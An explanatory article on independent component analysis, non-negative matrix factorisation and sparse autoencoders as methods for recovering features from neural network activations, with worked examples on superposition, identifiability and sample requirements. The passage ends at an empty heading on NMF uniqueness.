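# Independent component analysis, NMF and sparse autoencoders as baseline methods for finding features in neural network activations

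## Activations, features and the assumption the methods share

Independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are methods for splitting mixed signals into simpler parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, apply all three to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They hope that each part will match something a person can name, such as a curve in an image or a passage of Korean text. ICA and NMF developed in signal processing and statistics in the 1990s. Interpretability researchers began using SAEs widely only around 2023, but SAEs are now the usual choice. The older methods serve mostly as baselines, simpler alternatives that a newer method should outperform to justify its added complexity.

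Each layer of a neural network turns the output of the previous layer into a new list of numbers, one per neuron. The list a layer produces for a single input, such as a token (a word or piece of a word) or a patch of an image, is called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, using 8 billion activations. Each activation came from one token and contained 512 numbers. Geometrically, it is an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

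A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three versions of this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model, so whatever ICA, NMF or an SAE returns is a candidate feature until a further test supports it.

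### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to start is to interpret neurons one at a time, and this sometimes works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves at one particular orientation, and supported this interpretation with seven separate lines of evidence. Another neuron in the same network, labelled 4e:55, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts with no shared element, which suggests that the neuron is not responding to a visual quality common to them all. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean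 text.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network hard to label and to trace. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to show how this could work. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

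d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, produces the activation (1, 0). To measure how strongly each feature is present, we project the activation onto that feature's arrow by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference caused by the overlap. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference and gives the correct answer of 1, 0, 0.

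The readings are less accurate when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them. Packing extra features into a layer is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. The neurons in this example are also polysemantic. The first rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, and the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

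Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy network compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

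Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example in which one on-off neuron must help predict the next token. Exactly one of four equally likely features is present, and each predicts a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training on prediction loss therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no superposition is involved.

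### One equation with too many solutions

If features lie along directions other than the neurons' own, someone has to find those directions from the activations. ICA, NMF and SAEs all start from the same model, in which an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each direction d is called an atom, and the full list of atoms is the dictionary. The strengths s₁ to sₘ, which change from input to input, form the activation's code. (Many versions also add a vector that is the same for every input.) If the activations are the columns of a matrix X, the atoms the columns of D and the codes the columns of S, the model is X ≈ DS. Bricken and colleagues note that this is ordinary matrix factorisation, which is not specific to neural networks.

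The trouble is that the equation has endless solutions. Take any invertible matrix M. Multiply D by M and S by its inverse, and the product does not change:

DS = (DM)(M⁻¹S)

Suppose a layer has one direction for cats, (1, 0), and one for cars, (0, 1). A picture with cat at strength 3 and car at strength 1 gives the activation (3, 1). A second dictionary with the directions "cat plus car", (1, 1), and "cat minus car", (1, −1), rebuilds the same activation exactly with strengths 2 and 1, and it can do the same for every other picture. Elhage and colleagues use this pair to illustrate the intuition that cat and car seem like features, while their sum and difference seem like mixtures. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so that measure can't be used to choose between them.

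An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, adds a further ambiguity because different codes can produce the same activation even when D is known. The three arrows in the superposition example add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) all produce the activation (1, 0). Only the preference for few non-zero entries singles out (1, 0, 0). Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

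Every method therefore adds a constraint to the equation. ICA requires statistically independent components, NMF requires non-negative numbers, and SAEs are trained to produce codes with few non-zero entries. A solution is identifiable if the data and the constraint together determine it up to harmless changes. These are reordering the atoms, flipping the signs of an atom and its strengths together, or doubling an atom's length while halving its strengths. The right constraint depends on facts about the network that nobody knows in advance, including how many features there are. According to Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, NMF makes most sense if a layer holds fewer features than dimensions, and SAEs if it holds more. They left open which is the case and proposed experiments to find out.

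The atoms this process produces are learned axes, unlike the neuron basis, which is the network's own coordinates. The neuron basis has one axis per neuron and needs no fitting. Learned axes can point in any direction, and they depend on the method, the sample of activations and the number of atoms the researcher chose.

Whether the neuron basis is special depends on the layer. It has no special status in word embeddings, the vectors in which a language model first represents its tokens. Elhage and colleagues show this with the same algebra as above. Applying M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that multiply them changes the coordinates but not the network's outputs. This does not work for a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. Such a layer somewhat favors features that align with neurons, though features often do not align.

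### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, is the simplest example of a method that uses a constraint to remove the freedom in D and S. It requires the atoms to be perpendicular to one another and ranks them by variance. PCA subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then finds the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The resulting atoms are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the activations, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its atom. If no two eigenvalues are equal, the atoms are unique apart from their signs.

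PCA has two properties that the other methods lack. For any k, its first k atoms give the smallest squared reconstruction error that any k directions can achieve (the Eckart–Young theorem), and asking for more atoms does not change the earlier ones. NMF does not guarantee this, as Hänni and colleagues point out, so a wrong guess at the number of features can change every atom it returns.

PCA's atoms still may not be features. Suppose the directions for cat and car overlap, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, and the two strengths vary independently and by equal amounts. The first PCA axis is then "cat plus car", with 90% of the variance, and the second is "cat minus car". PCA returns these mixtures because its axes must be perpendicular, and the cat and car directions are not. Superposition is a bigger problem, because PCA can return at most two atoms in two dimensions and so cannot recover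 all three features at 120 degrees. If those features appear one at a time and equally often, the variance is the same in every direction and doesn't determine which axes PCA returns.

Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 benchmark PCA did worse than most other baselines, and worse than SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, although it has beaten SAEs in some tests of locating where a model stores information. PCA is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that cannot improve on it has learned little beyond which directions have the most variance.

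### The axis assumption

PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs disagree about which directions to choose, but all of them presuppose that directions are the right thing to look for. Written out, the axis assumption has three parts:

1. Contributions add up. The activation for an input with several features is the sum of what each feature contributes.
2. Each feature has one strength. A single number records how much of the feature is present.
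3. The direction is fixed. A feature points the same way on every input, whatever else is present.

All three are built into X ≈ DS, because the product is a sum, the code holds one number per atom, and D does not vary with the input. The assumption requires only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, to be linear. A feature can still be a complicated function of the input, as working out whether a picture contains a dog may take many non-linear steps.

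It is reasonable to expect something like this, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's output before applying its non-linearity, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a fixed direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues argue that the network would need more than one step to pick out a feature stored in some curved way. To interpret a feature's strength, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes properties that come in degrees, like furriness, from things that are either present or absent, like the Golden Gate Bridge. For the latter, the strength is better read as how much evidence the input gives for the thing, or how much the thing matters for predicting the next token.

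Researchers call this assumption the "linear representation hypothesis", but they have used the name for several different claims. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two of them. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah considers linearity much more important, because most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features needed several dimensions, but would go "back to the drawing board" if linearity failed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) agrees that a feature can occupy a plane and still count as linear.

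One-dimensionality matters for the methods compared here, though, because an SAE cannot return a plane as a single unit. If a network stores the days of the week around a circle, as some language models appear to, the SAE has to cover the circle with several atoms, and whoever interprets the atoms has to notice that they belong together. Even then, the right description can be unclear, because such circles can also emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows.

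Whether a feature lies on one axis also depends on how the researcher describes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used the model's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers had the classifiers predict, from the same activations, whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

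The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute. ICA, NMF and SAEs need an intermediate version, in which enough of the features a researcher cares about are linear directions, and few papers check this. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty works that take the hypothesis as a premise for tools such as SAEs, and two that test it statistically. A good fit is not evidence for the hypothesis, because a full set of PCA components reconstructs any collection of activations perfectly, whatever shape the features have.

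### How researchers score a dictionary

Because the true features are unknown, researchers fall back on indirect measures. Four of them recur in nearly every comparison.

L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in a code. A low L0 means a person has only a few atoms to inspect for each input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200. PCA and ICA codes rarely contain exact zeros, so their L0 is the number of components unless someone sets the small entries to zero.

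Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. With x̂ for the reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation, the formula is

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses the same quantity to test additivity directly, measuring how much of an image's activation a sum of one vector per concept accounts for. Even when explained variance is high, the part the reconstruction misses may matter to the network. Many studies therefore also substitute the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The resulting score, called loss recovered, is 1 if the predictions are no worse and 0 if they are as bad as when the whole activation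 is set to zero.

Lowering an SAE's L0 tends to lower its explained variance, and for years developers judged new SAEs mainly by how well they balanced the two. Karvonen and colleagues say a good balance is necessary but not sufficient. In their extreme example, an SAE with unlimited atoms could store every activation as its own atom, which would give an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction without explaining anything about the activations.

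The automated interpretability score is meant to measure whether a person could understand an atom. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. One language model reads passages on which a latent (one entry of an SAE's code) is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses only that description to predict where else the latent will be active. In the original version, it predicts the activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAEBench uses an easier variant in which the model picks out whole passages where the latent is active, and the score is its accuracy. Descriptions that are too broad can do well under the correlation score. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't",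 the description "the word stop" will still predict much of its activity.

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead. The researcher takes inputs labelled for, say, positive and negative sentiment, picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on their activations alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept fairly well. The method only works for concepts with labelled data, and high accuracy does not show that the network uses those latents.

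A method can do well on all four measures without having found the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, distinguishes four outcomes: recovering the true structure, giving atoms meanings that people can use to make predictions, identifying what the network actually computes, and being useful for a task. Only artificial data with known features allows a direct test of recovery.

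The measures are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one fixed SAE five times, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability. For probing with one latent, it was 0.035 on the standard set of 5 datasets and 0.004 on a newer set of 113. Similar SAEs were even harder to tell apart. Among four variants of one SAE design, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

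## What independent component analysis recovers

ICA removes the freedom in X ≈ DS by requiring the strengths to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices. The weights are unknown, but ICA can recover both voices because they vary independently. The ICA literature calls the original signals sources. In a network layer, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the feature strengths to the voices.

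Hyvärinen and Oja also describe an experiment in which the researchers created some of the sources themselves. Vigário and colleagues recorded the magnetic field around a person's head with 122 sensors while the person blinked, moved their eyes and bit their teeth. They also put a digital watch a metre away. ICA returned separate components for the biting, eye movements, blinks and heartbeat, and for the watch after the researchers filtered out slow signals.

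Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation, which PCA already achieves. Suppose a pair of strengths is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero.

### Centring and whitening

ICA first subtracts the average activation. It then whitens the data, which means transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The simplest way is to rotate the data onto the PCA axes and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation:

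z = Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − x̄)

The columns of E are the PCA axes, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their variances.

For example, PCA failed to recover the overlapping cat and car directions. Measured along the two PCA axes, the cat direction is (0.95, 0.32) and the car direction is (0.95, −0.32). If both strengths have a variance of 1, the standard deviations along the axes are 1.34 and 0.45. Dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis turns the directions into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular.

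The same happens for any set of independent sources, as long as there are no more sources than dimensions. Whitening therefore reduces the search for D to the search for a rotation. In two dimensions, D has four unknown numbers before whitening and one unknown angle afterwards. Many researchers also discard the PCA axes with the least variance at this stage, which reduces noise and shortens the search.

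### The least Gaussian direction

ICA uses the shape of the distribution to determine the angle, because whitening has removed all the correlations. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals tends to be closer to a Gaussian, the bell curve, than the signals themselves. So a direction that mixes several sources should look more Gaussian than one that contains a single source.

The classical measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a signal y with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, it is

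κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. If the sources are independent and w is a direction of length 1 in the whitened space, the projection onto w has excess kurtosis

κ(w) = w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …

where wᵢ is the cosine between w and the direction of source i, and κᵢ is that source's excess kurtosis.

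If the cat and car strengths both follow a Laplace distribution, the excess kurtosis at an angle φ from the cat direction is 3(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ). This is 3 at 0 degrees, 2.4 at 20 degrees, 1.5 at 45 degrees, and 3 again at 90 degrees, where the car direction lies. The PCA axes are at 45 degrees, where excess kurtosis is lowest, so they are the worst choice by this measure. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves more generally that the absolute value of excess kurtosis is largest only along the directions of individual sources, unless every source has an excess kurtosis of zero.

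### FastICA

Kurtosis raises each value to the fourth power, so a few outliers can dominate it. FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, usually replaces the fourth power with a function G that grows more slowly, such as G(u) = log cosh u. It looks for the directions w that maximise

(E[G(w·z)] − E[G(ν)])²

where ν is a Gaussian signal with a variance of 1. With g for the derivative of G and g′ for the derivative of g, the algorithm runs as follows:

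1. Start from a random direction w of length 1.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w.
3. Rescale w⁺ to length 1 and use it as the new w.
4. Repeat until the old and new directions agree, ignoring sign.

Hyvärinen and Oja derive the second step from Newton's method for solving equations. At a maximum, E[z g(w·z)] must be parallel to w. Newton's method normally requires inverting a large matrix at each step, but for whitened data that matrix is approximately a multiple of the identity, so inverting it only takes division by a scalar.

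With kurtosis as the measure, the update replaces each cosine wᵢ with κᵢwᵢ³ before rescaling, so the largest cosine quickly dominates. In the cat and car example, a search that starts 30 degrees from the cat direction is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.4 degrees after two and less than 0.0001 degrees after three.

To find more than one component, FastICA must keep its searches from converging on the same source. It can find the components one at a time, subtracting from each new w its projection onto the directions already found, or it can update all the directions together and make them perpendicular after every step.

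### When the solution is unique

Pierre Comon proved the basic identifiability theorem in 1994. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) restates it for activations that are exactly x = Ds, where D is invertible, the sources are independent and not constant, and there are as many sources as dimensions. The distribution of x then determines D, up to the order, sign and scale of the atoms, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The result extends to fewer sources than dimensions, as long as no atom is a weighted sum of the others.

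The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose a second dictionary also gives independent components. Each of these components is a weighted sum of the true sources, so no non-Gaussian source can appear in two of them. A single Gaussian source can't either, because it would be the only source the two components shared and would make them correlated. Each component therefore contains exactly one source.

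This argument fails if two sources are Gaussian. After whitening, their joint distribution looks the same from every angle. Any rotation of the two sources gives another pair of independent Gaussian signals, so the original pair can't be identified from any amount of data. PCA has the same problem when two components have equal variance, but ICA has it for Gaussian sources whatever their variances.

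Forré proves that the atoms remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise with any covariance, provided the atoms are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs meets the second condition, because a feature with such a part would almost never be exactly zero.

The theorem guarantees nothing about data that violate its assumptions, and FastICA does not detect such violations. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the algorithm still returns directions that are far from Gaussian, but these need not be independent sources. Features in a language model probably violate the assumption of independence, since a passage of Korean text is less likely than an English one to contain English dialogue.

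### Sparsity or independence?

Superposition requires features to be sparse, and sparse signals tend to have high kurtosis. Take a feature that is present with probability p and has a Gaussian strength with variance σ² whenever it is present. Its overall variance is pσ² and its average fourth power is 3pσ⁴, so its excess kurtosis is

3pσ⁴ / (pσ²)² − 3 = 3/p − 3

This gives 3 at p = 0.5, 27 at p = 0.1 and 297 at p = 0.01. A feature can be Gaussian whenever it is present and still be extremely non-Gaussian overall.

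A non-Gaussian signal can have zero excess kurtosis. Forré gives the example of a signal that is zero on two-thirds of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1. Comon's theorem covers this signal because it isn't Gaussian, but a search based on kurtosis cannot find it.

Brain imaging researchers have argued over whether ICA exploits independence or sparsity. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies and colleagues (2009) concluded that FastICA and Infomax, another popular ICA algorithm, work well on brain scans because they handle sparse components effectively, not because the components are independent. Their evidence included tests on artificial images, each showing an active box on a background. Both algorithms separated two such images when the boxes were small, even if the images were somewhat dependent, but failed with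 medium and large boxes even when the images were independent.

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with independent sources and calculated the sources' kurtosis. They added a very large box, which was almost the least sparse case possible under the original definition of sparsity. They also added a more flexible algorithm, ICA-EBM. They counted a separation error below 0.1 as good.

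| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

FastICA and Infomax failed where the excess kurtosis was close to zero and did best where it was highest, although that was the least sparse case. ICA-EBM separated the sources in all four cases. The medium and large boxes also gave distributions with two peaks, whereas the default Infomax assumes a single peak and heavy tails.

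Calhoun and colleagues also rejected a second example, in which ICA separated two components that Daubechies and colleagues had described as Gaussian. Since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, Daubechies and colleagues took this as a sign that sparsity was responsible. But each component switched at random between a narrow and a wide Gaussian, and such a mixture, like the switched-on feature above, is not Gaussian. The two components had excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5.

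The reply is convincing about the boxes, but part of the disagreement is over which level counts as zero. Daubechies and colleagues measured sparsity from the background level, so a box that fills most of the image is not sparse. Measured from the level of the box, the same image is sparse, because only the small background area is nonzero. Calhoun and colleagues themselves show that the sparsity score depends on this choice, and they accept that ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not strictly independent. For network activations, this means FastICA may find sparse features that are somewhat dependent, but Comon's theorem does not guarantee it.

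### What superposition does to ICA

Consider a layer with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, each along a random direction. The features are independent and equally strong, and each is present on 1% of inputs with a Gaussian strength, so about 32 are present at once. The excess kurtosis of a projection onto w is then

κ(w) = 297 × Σcᵢ⁴ / (Σcᵢ²)²

where cᵢ is the cosine between w and the direction of feature i.

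For a random w, the squares of its cosines with the feature directions add up to about 32, and the fourth powers of those cosines add up to about 0.94. The excess kurtosis is therefore 297 × 0.94 / 32², or about 0.27. If w is a feature's direction, that feature adds 1 to each sum, and the excess kurtosis is 297 × 1.94 / 33², or about 0.53. The contrast would be far greater without superposition. With only 100 features along perpendicular directions, a feature direction would have an excess kurtosis of 297 and a random direction about 9.

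This calculation replaces the two sums with their expected values and measures cosines before whitening. Neither matters much here, because random directions differ from 0.27 by only about 0.01 and the variance along any direction is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times the average. The calculation also assumes that all features are independent, equally common and equally strong, which is a more serious limitation. A feature with a larger variance would stand out more, and a weaker one could disappear among the random directions.

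With enough data, a difference between 0.53 and 0.27 is easy to detect. The greater obstacle is that ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it can find no more than 100 of the 3,200 features, or about 3%.

Even those 100 will not all be accurate, because the components must be perpendicular after whitening and random feature directions are not. Suppose FastICA has found 50 features exactly. A direction perpendicular to all 50 can reach a cosine of only about 0.7 with a typical remaining feature, which lowers its excess kurtosis to about 0.33. The search can favour features that happen to fit better, but each component it finds leaves fewer directions to choose from, and the first 99 determine the last.

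### More sources than dimensions

The limit of one component per dimension comes from searching for a rotation. The data can determine many more directions: if no source is Gaussian, they determine an overcomplete dictionary as long as no two of its atoms are parallel, a result Wang and Seigal credit to Eriksson and Koivunen.

Wang and Seigal worked out when a dictionary is identifiable if one source may be Gaussian. They show that in two dimensions, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are not identifiable when the third source is Gaussian, because replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2) and adjusting the sources can produce exactly the same data. In n dimensions, randomly chosen atoms are identifiable up to a total of n(n − 1)/2, apart from a few small exceptions. For 100 dimensions the limit is 4,950, which is above the 3,200 features in the example.

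Using more than n atoms creates two problems. The first is that knowing the atoms is no longer enough to find their strengths in an activation. A single matrix multiplication gives the strengths when there are at most n linearly independent atoms, but with more than n, finding them requires a further constraint, such as sparsity.

The second drawback is the amount of computation required. Wang and Seigal's algorithm works on a four-dimensional array of fourth-order cumulants, which extend excess kurtosis to combinations of up to four coordinates. It splits this array into one term per non-Gaussian source, gets each source's atom from its term, and then uses the ordinary covariances to find the atom of the Gaussian source. The array has about 4.4 million distinct entries for 100 dimensions and about 2.9 billion for a layer of 512 neurons, and each entry has to be estimated from data.

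### Nonlinear mixing

Dropping the assumption that features add up linearly has worse consequences. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing can be any smooth nonlinear function, independent components always exist but are far from unique.

In a two-neuron layer, we can replace the first neuron's value with its percentile among all activations, and the second neuron's value with its percentile among only those activations that have the same value on the first neuron. For any continuous data, the two new numbers are independent of each other and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Starting with the second neuron generally gives a different independent pair. Since the procedure produces independent components from any continuous data, their independence is no evidence that they are real.

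Nonlinear ICA therefore needs additional information. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), for example, extends Comon's approach to sources that change over time. Linear ICA on activations avoids the problem only if the axis assumption holds.

### How much data FastICA needs

Identifiability describes what unlimited data would determine. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied how many samples FastICA needs in practice. They used artificial data that were Gaussian in every direction except one, which FastICA had to find from a random start.

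With n² samples in n dimensions, independent component analysis made no progress. With n^3.2, it improved slowly and erratically, and with n⁴ it found the direction within a few steps. When n is large, a single step with far fewer than n⁴ samples provably cannot recover the direction.

A rough calculation with the kurtosis version of the update explains the fourth power. In 100 dimensions, a random starting direction has a cosine of about 0.1 with the target. The update cubes this, so the signal towards the target is only about 0.001. Estimating the averages from N samples adds a random error of about √(100/N). With 10,000 samples, the error is about 100 times the signal. It falls to the size of the signal only at 100 million (100⁴) samples.

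Other methods need far fewer samples. According to Ricci and colleagues, an exhaustive search could detect the direction with a number of samples proportional to n, but its running time grows exponentially. The best efficient algorithms need about n². Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs about n³ when applied to the ICA objective, and a smoothed version that uses kurtosis as the measure needs about n². Auddy and Yuan have shown that FastICA also needs only about n² if it starts from a specially constructed direction.

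For the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, n⁴ is about 69 billion, more than eight times the number of activations they used. This comparison probably overstates the number of samples needed for strongly non-Gaussian data. In the rough calculation, a feature with excess kurtosis κ gives a signal κ times as large, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about κ². Superposition removes most of this advantage. Among the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each feature's effective κ is about 0.3 instead of 297.

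Real images are easier for FastICA than the artificial data. On patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made no progress with 2n patches but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2n². Ricci and colleagues ruled out asymmetry in the data as the explanation, because the usual choices of G treat positive and negative values alike and so cannot detect it. Their preferred explanation is that images are unusually far from Gaussian. The inability to detect asymmetry could also matter for network features that only take positive strengths, since FastICA makes no use of their skew.

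There is also some evidence that networks tend to learn non-Gaussian directions. ICA applied to image patches finds edge detectors similar to those in the first layer of image classifiers, whereas PCA finds patterns that spread across the whole patch. Ricci and colleagues tracked three classifiers during training and saw the excess kurtosis of their first-layer outputs rise sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. They examined the filters of one classifier over time, and its edge detectors formed during the same period. In language models, Liu and Han (2026, *ICA Lens*) found that SAE directions are more non-Gaussian than random ones, and ICA directions more so still, although they had to modify FastICA to make it work reliably on these activations.

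## What non-negative matrix factorisation recovers

NMF does not require the strengths to be independent. It restricts signs instead: no activation, atom or strength may contain a negative number. The NMF literature writes the dictionary as W and the codes as H, so the model X ≈ DS becomes

X ≈ WH, with every entry of X, W and H at least zero

NMF rules out the earlier dictionary of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", because "cat minus car", (1, −1), has a negative entry. It still allows "cat plus car", but that atom can't accurately reconstruct a picture of a cat alone, because no other atom can subtract the car. Lee and Seung's *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* contrasts this with PCA, whose atoms partly cancel one another in a reconstruction. Without cancellation, an atom that contains too much causes an error on every input that lacks the extra part, so atoms tend to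 shrink to parts that occur together.

### Multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung minimise the squared error ‖X − WH‖² by starting from positive numbers and alternating two updates:

H ← H ∘ (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W ∘ (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. For each strength, the numerator measures how well the atom matches the activation, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. The strength grows when the reconstruction contains too little of the atom, because the ratio is then above 1, and shrinks when it contains too much. A non-negative strength stays non-negative because the update multiplies it by a non-negative ratio.

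If the activation is (3, 3) and the atoms are fixed at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the correct strengths are 1 and 1. Starting strengths of 2 and 1 give a reconstruction of (5, 4), which is too large. Multiplying them by the two ratios, 9/14 and 9/13, gives new strengths of 1.29 and 0.69. This step cuts the squared error from 5 to 0.18. Progress then slows, and near the solution each step removes only about a ninth of the remaining error in the strengths.

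Lee and Seung prove that neither update can increase the reconstruction error. The updates can still settle on a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere, because the problem is convex in W alone and in H alone but not in both together. Finding the best factorisation is NP-hard in general.

### The cone around the data

With non-negative strengths, two atoms can produce only the activations in the wedge between them. More atoms produce a cone, with the atoms as its edges. Donoho and Stodden use this picture in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) to work out when NMF has a unique solution. An exact factorisation corresponds to a cone that contains all the activations and lies in the region where no coordinate is negative, so the solution is unique if only one such cone exists.

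Often there are many. Two different dictionaries fit the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) exactly:

| Activation | Strengths with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths with atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |

Any wedge with a width between these two also works. If the data includes the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the narrower wedges no longer contain all of it, and a wedge wider than the axes would need an atom with a negative entry, so the only possible atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

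Those atoms are the two neurons. The neurons are an exact solution for any layer with non-negative activations, because a dictionary with one atom per neuron reconstructs the activations perfectly. So if NMF with as many atoms as neurons has a unique exact solution, that solution is the neuron basis. To find anything else, a researcher has to use fewer atoms or add another constraint.

### When the solution is unique

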